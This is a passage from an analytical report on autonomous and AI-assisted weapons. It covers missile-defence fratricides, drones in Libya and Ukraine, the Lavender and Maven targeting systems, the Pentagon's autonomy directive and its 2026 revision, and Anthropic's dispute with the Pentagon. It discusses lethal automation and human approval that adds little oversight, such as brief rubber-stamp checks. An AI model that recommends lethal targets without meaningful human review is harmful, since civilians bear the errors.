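A third accident was largely due to human error. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for its gunners, and both crew members ejected. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the weather was good and the target was made of radar-reflecting material, yet the ship's Phalanx gun aimed at the aircraft. According to National Security Journal, a review board found that the gun was under manual control and that an officer had ordered it to fire while the A-6 was still within range.

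### Where the faults lay

| Case | Settings | Machine's classification | Sensor data | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad | Wrong, but as programmed | No IFF reply | Crew trusted the symbol |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, so "ready" meant "fire" | Reported a missile | False track, on Hawley's account | Officer gave the order without realising its effect |
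| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No fault reported | Sound | Sound | Crew misread the data |
| F/A-18, 2024 | No fault reported | IFF software faulty | IFF and data link failing | Captain misjudged; slow to cease fire |
| Iwo Jima, 1989 | Ignored what lay beyond the target | Correct at first; drone still a threat as it fell | Sound | Nobody stopped the gun in time |
| A-6, 1996 | Manual control | Locked onto the wrong object | Aircraft and target both in view | Order to fire came too early |

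The human check failed in every row, but that does not show that such checks are useless, because when an operator rejects a false target there is no accident to investigate. Montgomery quotes Riggs, who was with a Patriot battalion in 2003, as saying that operators repeatedly saw missiles on their screens that did not exist or were really American aircraft. Most of those false tracks did not lead to a launch, but without a count of them, nobody can calculate how often the crews caught the machine's mistakes.

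The settings were the easiest fault to correct, because investigators could compare Patriot's criteria with the missiles Iraq possessed and conclude that the criteria should be narrower. This supports the defenders' view that well-chosen limits can prevent deaths. But the specialists who set these limits had years to prepare and still missed the problem until two men had died.

### From radar tracks to trucks

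The successes of these systems are weak evidence that a weapon using a learned classifier to target vehicles can be trusted. A ballistic missile moves like almost nothing else in the sky, whereas a military truck may look exactly like a civilian one. Friendly aircraft carry transponders and follow agreed routes, but civilian vehicles do neither. Roads are also much more crowded than the sky. A busy city road can carry 41,000 vehicles a day, so a weapon with Patriot's error rate of two per 41,000 would attack two wrong vehicles there every day.

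Testing would also be harder. After trials in 2004 and 2005, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. To test a weapon for use over a town, testers would have to simulate the town's traffic.

The failures are more relevant, since most of them did not depend on how the machine classified objects. Whatever method it used, crews would still lose concentration and misunderstand its operating modes, and equipment would still fail without warning. Patriot's history also shows that fixed rules can work poorly in a new setting, even when they are explicit and engineers can inspect them. The firing logic that suited Safeguard at the edge of space caused trouble when the Army used it in Patriot, among aircraft.

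The newer weapons have two advantages. A learned system with a camera might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile, which Patriot could not do using flight profiles. Commanders could also set a much stricter threshold for attack than they would accept for defence, because not attacking a doubtful truck means only a missed opportunity, while a ship may sink if its defences fire too late.

Mistaken strikes on ground targets would be harder to investigate. The British inquiry had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witness statements from both countries, because the US Army was an ally and cooperated. After a strike on a truck in enemy territory, the attacker may never reach the site, and the people who do are unlikely to see the weapon's records.

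## Evidence from Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In 2026, investigators in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia recovered small computers from Russian drones that had struck the city. The data was unencrypted, so they could read the weapons' records. Such finds are unusual. Most public information about automated attacks on ground targets comes from soldiers, companies and governments with something to gain or lose. The debate also often treats very different machines as one, so it helps to sort the cases by what the machine did.

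| Case | What the machine did | What people chose | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | Could attack without a link to its operator; nobody has proved that it did | Unknown | Possibly an autonomous weapon |
| Self-guiding drones, Ukraine and Russia | Steer into an object in the last stretch of flight | The object | Semi-autonomous |
| Molniya drone, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Reportedly looked for its own target at the end of the flight | A petrol station | Probably autonomous |
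| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Reportedly marked people as suspected militants | Whether to strike each person | Decision support |
| Maven, Iran, 2026 | Helped to propose targets | Whether to strike each target | Decision support |

### Libya: what the UN panel left open

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked the capital, Tripoli. Turkey supplied the government with advisers, jammers and drones, including the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor aircraft that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, reported that drones hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It attributed these attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems were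 programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

Several news outlets reported that machines might have hunted people on their own for the first time, but the Panel did not claim this. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which weapon made which attack, and a drone that can work without a link to its operator may still have had one. The Panel attributed no death to a Kargu-2. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's air-defence systems, though The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took it to mean his soldiers.

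Specialists interpret the evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that the Panel's wording "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to choose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted only that crews could have used the Kargu-2 this way. He also pointed out that the battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Wreckage would not show whether a person or the software selected the target, because a Kargu-2 looks the same in either case.

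STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the drone, advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to vehicles and people. After the Panel's report, STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacks autonomously. He said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the drone carries it out, according to The EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia. The company had reason to impress buyers before the report and to reassure critics after it. Both statements could be true, since software can recognise a person and then wait for an operator to press the button, but neither establishes how crews in Libya used the drone.

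Nobody has published the limits those crews set, so it is impossible to check whether the drones stayed within them. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues, much as Schmitt and Thurnher do, that commanders could largely solve the problem of distinction by keeping the drone away from civilians. He also points out that retreating soldiers are lawful targets, but soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight are not, and geographic limits do not separate the two groups. A camera might detect that a man has dropped his rifle, but it may not detect that he is unconscious or bleeding internally, and some wounded men cannot drop their rifles. A Kargu-2 that attacked a retreating column on its own could therefore have stayed within every limit and still killed people whom the law protects.

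The Panel's list of arms sent to the government's side also includes a Harpy, recorded in April 2020. The Harpy is clearly autonomous, but it targets radars, so whoever used it did not rely on software to distinguish fighters from civilians.

### Ukraine: the pilot marks the target and the drone finishes the attack

Both armies in Ukraine use software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight, mainly because of jamming. A pilot normally steers by live video and sends commands by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out those commands with a stronger signal, and its advantage grows as the drone approaches. In the simplest case, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from the jammer. The pilot is 100 times as far away, so the jammer's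 signal at the drone is 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. Hills and buildings may weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends.

With self-guidance, the drone no longer needs the link at this point. While the picture is still good, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores what the marked area looks like, searches each new video frame for the closest match, and steers to keep the match in the centre. This process does not use radio, so a jammer cannot interrupt it. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, discusses how jamming may become less effective and what dummy targets can achieve instead. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI also helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their routes under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace an operator.

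The pilot's mark is a much tighter limit than a search area. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers its last 300 metres in ten seconds, which leaves little time for the scene to change. The limit fails if the software switches to another vehicle. If the pilot marks a civilian van by mistake, the drone hits it while staying within the limit.

A higher hit rate, which supporters of self-guidance often cite, need not mean that a machine is good at choosing targets. Suppose 60 of 100 piloted drones lose their link near the target and miss, and half of the other 40 hit, for a hit rate of 20%. If self-guidance lets the 60 hit as often as the others, the rate rises to 50%, even though people still choose every target. A reported hit rate might also leave out drones that crashed on the way or include hits on the wrong vehicle.

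Figures are hard to check because armies at war and companies selling drones hold the flight records, and both benefit from high numbers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war in Ukraine one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). He founded Perennial Autonomy, one of the main military companies bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. His experience makes his view worth hearing, but an independent count of flights, hits and mistakes would be better evidence.

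Some software now finds the target as well as following it. Martyshchenko's Radio Liberty report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, with no operator") quotes a delighted user, who says the pilot may not even see the target when the AI picks it out from a kilometre away and puts a square around it. If the pilot then has to accept the square, a human is still in the loop. But a pilot who cannot see the target has no independent way to check the software, much like the participants in the missile experiment.

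### Zaporizhzhia: the drone looks for its own target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been flying without human control. *NYT* (2026), by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, summarises the evidence. Ukrainian specialists believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its final target there by itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.

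The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is fairly good. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. That does not prove that software selected the target, because a drone without a link to an operator can also fly to coordinates set before launch. Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. It held pictures of the terrain, which help a drone to stay on course, and code that reportedly identified the kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. The code is the most direct evidence that software selected the target, but the press accounts of its contents rely on Ukrainian experts.

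Outsiders have confirmed part of Ukraine's account. Reporters photographed the computers in two of the wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed they were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot trace those that pass through resellers. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine has an interest in publicising the deaths and the Western parts, though it had reported finding similar wreckage before the attack.

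According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target, so the deaths may not have resulted from poor target selection by the machine. A test of how well its software recognised propane tanks would not have detected this fault. The drone also stayed fairly close to where its operator had sent it. Defenders of autonomous weapons could fairly say that the deaths are weak evidence about target selection by machines.

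They are stronger evidence about what people might put inside the limits. The operator had sent an explosive drone to look for propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. If the drone had hit the tanks, it might have killed more people than it did. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of the station, and without such use it was a civilian object that nobody could lawfully attack. A limit on place or target type protects civilians only if the person who sets it is trying to protect them, which is why Wood had to assume good faith.

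It is debatable whether the drone was even an autonomous weapon, and the answer depends on how widely it could search and what it would have done if it had found no propane tanks at the station. If it could attack only the tanks at that station, Russia could argue that its operator had chosen a specific group of targets and that the drone only picked one of them. The chair in Geneva allowed for groups that the attackers have identified themselves. If the drone could attack any propane tank it found on its approach, it was finding targets within a category and was clearly autonomous.

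Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her claim does not cover military deaths or other countries' weapons. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody had reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests, but Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the places where those drones come down.

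### Gaza: Lavender and the twenty-second check

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects to be killed. Officers then authorised the strikes. If that is right, Lavender is decision-support software and not an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything itself. Its use still bears on whether the person who approves a strike makes any real decision.

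Longreads (2024) quotes allegations that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without checking why the machine had chosen a name or examining the intelligence behind the choice. One source described the human role as often just a "rubber stamp". Officers reportedly spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

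On those figures, a list of 10,000 names would contain about 1,000 errors, and one officer working without a break could approve the whole list in about 56 hours. Checking that the target was a man would remove few of the errors, because it would not show whether he was a fighter. If nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, 900 of the 1,000 errors would pass the check.

The 10% figure comes from sources whom Abraham does not name, and its meaning depends on who counts as a militant. An army that counts anyone who works for Hamas will record fewer errors than one that counts only fighters. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who die in a strike on a correctly identified militant, and strikes on a house that the militant has left.

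Israel rejects this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denies that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom the IDF may attack. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF says it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It adds that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF says it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

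Part of the disagreement is about words, since an officer can use a database as a list of targets whatever its makers intended. The army also describes its rules while Abraham's sources describe what officers did, so both could be accurate if officers in a hurry ignored the rules. Opinio Juris notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

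Outside experts have not been able to settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but says nobody can fully check the claims unless Israel opens its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military rely on faulty data and rough approximations. Records of how long officers spent on each approval and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute. Without them, nobody can tell whether officers checked the names or simply approved them.

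If Abraham's sources are right, the harm occurred within the limits commanders had set. They knew the software's approximate error rate, accepted it, and allowed high civilian casualties. If Israel is right, the limit was the analyst's independent check, and only a review of each strike can establish whether it worked. The allegations suggest how loosely an army under pressure might set the adjustable threshold of doubt that Schmitt and Thurnher propose for autonomous weapons.

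### Iran: Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's investigation. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

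Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike on the Iranian school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review also mentioned old satellite images and staff cuts to Bloomberg, which reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's findings in a strongly partisan newsletter. Its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates them, because the Pentagon has not officially blamed anything and over-reliance on AI is a human failing.

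Investigators began work on the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members who took part in it. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The investigation's findings had still not been released by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

The companies involved have said little that would establish the cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, which has had a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played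 in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision, though this is only his opinion.

These statements could all be true at once. If a database still lists a building under an earlier use, software working exactly as intended can retrieve that entry and recommend the building as a target, and an officer can then approve it. Palantir's and Amodei's defences would both hold in a narrow sense, but neither would explain why nobody noticed the school.

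The pace of the attacks may help explain it. If an analyst needs two hours to compare one target with fresh images, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 analysts working eight hours each. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the number struck in a day is not a measure of how long anyone spent on each. But a faster pace also leaves an army less time to learn from a mistake. If 1 in 200 target files is out of date, an army that strikes 50 targets a day will make one such mistake every four days on average, and can look for the cause before the next. An army that strikes 1,000 in a day will make about five before anyone has investigated the first.

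As far as public evidence shows, no machine exceeded its limits in Minab. The weapons hit a site that people had reportedly approved, as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A human in the loop approved an attack that killed about fifty times as many people as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did. This does not show that autonomous weapons are safer, because a Tomahawk carries far more explosive than a small drone. But as with the Tornado, human approval adds little protection if the approver has only the machine's information.

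*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the new software compares each target with recent images, a job that tired analysts may do badly, but it would add little if the software consulted the same old records. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the Minab strike as an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

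### How widely armed forces use autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are common in air and missile defence but still rare against targets on the ground. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used such weapons against certain types of military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close human supervision.

By August 2026 most of this description still held. Meduza reports that the armies in Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets that an operator had already chosen. Weapons that make the final choice themselves remained experimental. But the drone in Zaporizhzhia departed from nearly every part of the ICRC's description, because it flew into a city without supervision to look for objects that civilians use every day. The restraint that the ICRC described was only a customary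 practice of armed forces, and a commander can end it by changing a weapon's settings.

*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes the war as accelerating a competition for full autonomy. Jamming gives both armies a reason to automate the last seconds of a drone's flight, and later the choice of target. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country fighting for survival should weigh ethics against the need for autonomy. An army that believes it may lose the war is unlikely to wait for 30,000 test runs without a failure before it uses an autonomous weapon.

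Nobody can yet calculate how often these drones hit the wrong target. The American board that examined Patriot's errors could compare them with 41,000 known flights, but neither Russia nor Ukraine has published a comparable count for its autonomous drones. The physical evidence is also skewed towards failures. A drone that works usually destroys its computer, but some of those in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and left theirs intact for investigators. Ukrainian experts can learn a good deal from these computers about what the drones were built to attack, but not how many others flew, what they hit, or what they did when they found no target.

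## What armed forces require before such weapons are used

The Ukrainian experts could not tell what the drones in Zaporizhzhia did when they found no target. American rules require developers to determine what a weapon will do in that situation before it enters service. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, makes most of the defenders' claim official policy.

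### The claim as policy

Under the directive, the Department of Defense must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can use "appropriate levels of human judgment". The armed services must test each weapon realistically and establish training, doctrine and tactics for it. Together, these measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will do three things:

- work as expected against an enemy who adapts;
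- complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend;
- be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the damage they do.

A weapon that cannot keep to its time and area must break off the attack or get new input from an operator.

The directive follows the defenders' reasoning at almost every step but is stricter in one respect. Before development starts, senior officials must check that the weapon's targeting method and the plan for its use account for risks to anything that is not a target. The radar munition cannot detect buildings, so a plan that accounted for these risks would have to keep it away from them.

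The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no thresholds itself, such as a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is sensible, but it leaves "acceptable" undefined. One official might accept one wrong strike in every 100 and another only one in 10,000, and both could say they had followed the directive. Demonstrating the second standard would take about 100 times as many error-free trials.

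The services must also certify that operators have learned what a system can do and how to use it lawfully. They must review the training periodically so that crews and commanders understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions. These requirements address the weaknesses that Hawley found in Patriot training. But the Army also trained the Patriot crews of 2003, and it taught them to trust the system. The directive does not require trainees to practise on cases where the system is wrong.

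Two of the testing rules could conflict for a weapon with a learned classifier. Engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly when it behaves in unintended ways, and testers must confirm that changes have not weakened critical safety features. A quick repair leaves testers little time to look for faults that retraining has introduced.

### How large an area, and for how long

American forces restricted the area and duration of autonomous searches long before the directive. One example was CAPTOR, a mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, described in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The mine sat in deep water, listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them. The risk of a mistake was very low because the mine ignored surface ships, allied submarines knew where the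 minefields were, and there was almost nothing else at that depth to hit.

CNAS reports that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a flying munition that engineers developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, even though it did well in tests. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. Defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

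LOCAAS is good evidence that an armed force can refuse a weapon that works. It also shows why commanders want wide limits on the area a weapon may search. Suppose a launcher leaves a known position at 30 miles an hour in an unknown direction. After nine minutes it could be anywhere in a circle of about 64 square miles, slightly more than LOCAAS could search. After eighteen minutes the circle is four times as large.

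The directive sets no maximum area or time. The limits only have to match the commander's intent, and a commander trying to catch a fleeing launcher may need a very large area. A weapon can therefore search several towns and still satisfy this rule, if the commander intended that. The rules about law, testing and risks to non-targets determine whether the search is acceptable.

### Who must approve a weapon

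Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. Nor do weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect drones, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The radar munition would therefore need approval. Phalanx generally would not, and neither would Patriot, the type of weapon that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. Exempt weapons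 must still pass tests and a legal review.

Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This is one of the directive's best provisions, because a change of place reduced accuracy more than any other change in the radar-image experiments. Sending a munition approved for the desert into a town would probably require a new review. But somebody has to notice the change and judge it substantial, and the first person able to do so may be an officer in the middle of a campaign.

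The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules, but it lets the Pentagon skip its highest check during a war, when a weapon is most likely to meet conditions nobody planned for.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Developers may have avoided weapons that needed the review, or the reviews may have been secret. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. According to Breaking Defense, that year's revision added a flowchart and a working group to help developers through the process, but no major new limits on what they could build.

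Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop or, as CNAS points out, even on the loop. The official's statement is accurate only if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop, which is how Deveraux uses the phrase.

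### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

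The department's 2023 rules were still the latest known to the public in early December 2026. Press reports had not described a new version, though the department may have finished one without announcing it.

Revising the rules regularly makes sense for software that changes within months, but officials could loosen them before testers find out whether the new weapons justify looser rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how a faster process would protect American troops, allies and civilians. He warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that the country would close its bases to them.

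Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft-recognition experiments, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That is plausible where an unreliable weapon endangers the troops who use it, but the armed forces have less reason to notice when it endangers only civilians far away. Horowitz also thought Congress should put the central role of human judgement into law.

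Others want to change what the directive covers. It does not currently apply to systems that are not weapons, however much they influence what an officer attacks. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring some decision-support software under the directive's tests, perhaps including systems like Maven.

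### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add several requirements.

| | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
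| Stopping the weapon | It breaks off or asks an operator if it cannot keep to its time and area | Operators can supervise it, intervene, end the attack and take manual control |
| Records | Relevant staff can audit its technology and data sources | It keeps the data and logic behind its selection of targets |
| Failures in service | Programmes collect data after fielding | A repository holds failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
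| Who can change the rules | The Pentagon | Congress |

The draft also forbids using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Mark Kelly, who is associated with the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

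Read strictly, the rule on supervision would exclude the radar munition, because its crew cannot contact it after launch. The Pentagon could argue that the munition has a method of termination because it ends its own mission after 30 minutes, but it would be harder to argue that operators can supervise it or take manual control. How the rule is interpreted would matter a great deal for weapons built to work under jamming.

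The same munition would leave investigators no record of its attacks, because it destroys its computer when it strikes and cannot transmit anything beforehand. They could recover data only from test flights or from flights on which it found no target and landed. A weapon with a working link could send its camera picture and classification score just before impact.

The repository might improve the evidence more than any other part of the draft. A record of near misses would provide the kind of count missing for Patriot's false tracks in 2003, but crews would have to report mistakes that hurt no one. It would also warn other units about faults, as Deveraux hoped his shared database would.

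The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, telling it to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. The committee sent the bill to the full U.S. House of Representatives (2026) on 15 June, and around then the Senate's version had not yet reached the floor. Congress was still working on the annual bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. It is unclear whether the final bill will keep the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

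### Who would do the testing

The Senate draft makes DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, responsible for ensuring that these weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Yet Liang reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two thirds.

Under the directive, DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes, judges whether weapons have met the standards, and directs new tests after engineers change a system. The armed services do much of the testing themselves, so the cut would reduce independent scrutiny of trials more than the number of trials. That is a serious loss for learned systems, because they often fail in conditions that the developers did not think to test. A separate office has less reason than the developers to overlook those conditions.

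### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the 12th combatant command, the highest level of American military headquarters (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable for the new command. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. It also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", powers similar to those of the Army or Navy to buy equipment and develop forces. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his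 existing powers if Congress does not pass any.

The services now certify their own operators, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs develops doctrine that applies to all of them. The Senate draft, written before Hegseth's announcement, describes a robotics command that would take charge of "joint training, interoperability, doctrine development" and preparing forces. Liang reports that the draft would require this command, but the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its text as "permitting" one. It is not settled whether Hegseth's command would receive exactly these duties. Under the memo, the services were to receive guidance on robotics careers by 4 December, so the command's planners already expect some influence over who operates the weapons.

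A single command could correct some of the mistakes made with Patriot by keeping specialists in their jobs for longer and teaching every service about faults that one of them had found. But it would also combine duties that work better apart. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, reports that a Senate bill, S. 4784, would make the robotics command's commander the main operational test authority for these systems. The same officer would then promote the weapons, write the doctrine, train the crews and test whether the weapons, doctrine and training worked. DOT&E could still check the results, but that would be harder with a third of its present budget.

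The command's approved mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and at a lower cost than the enemy spends to counter them. Vincent quotes the mission at length, and it does not mention reliability or human judgement. A mission statement need not list every duty, but officers tend to be promoted for achieving the goals it lists.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

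Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons rested mainly on reliability. In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, though he thought the weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". On this view, an AI supplier should have no more say in choosing missions than a truck manufacturer has. A practical argument for this position is that commanders cannot rely on software when planning an operation if its maker might restrict it partway through.

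The company knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but it does not know the mission, the enemy or the alternatives. The Pentagon knows those things and answers to an elected government, but it cannot learn the model's weaknesses from the contract. A general-purpose model is also harder to test than a target classifier because it accepts a far wider range of inputs. Giving either side the authority to decide would not make the model more reliable, and a poor test result would not show that a company should have a veto.

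Under the Pentagon's own directive, a weapon that used Claude to select targets would need testing, a legal review and, in most cases, senior approval. The Pentagon could argue that these requirements already protect against unreliable models. But "any lawful use" is a lower standard, because existing law does not ban autonomous weapons as such or require three senior officials to approve them. The protection therefore depends on the directive, which the Pentagon is now rewriting. Anthropic's restriction is also limited, because the Pentagon can buy a model from a company that does not impose one.

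The June memorandum turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and commanders remain personally accountable. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. Waivers can last at most a year. It is unclear whether Anthropic and the Pentagon have since settled their dispute.

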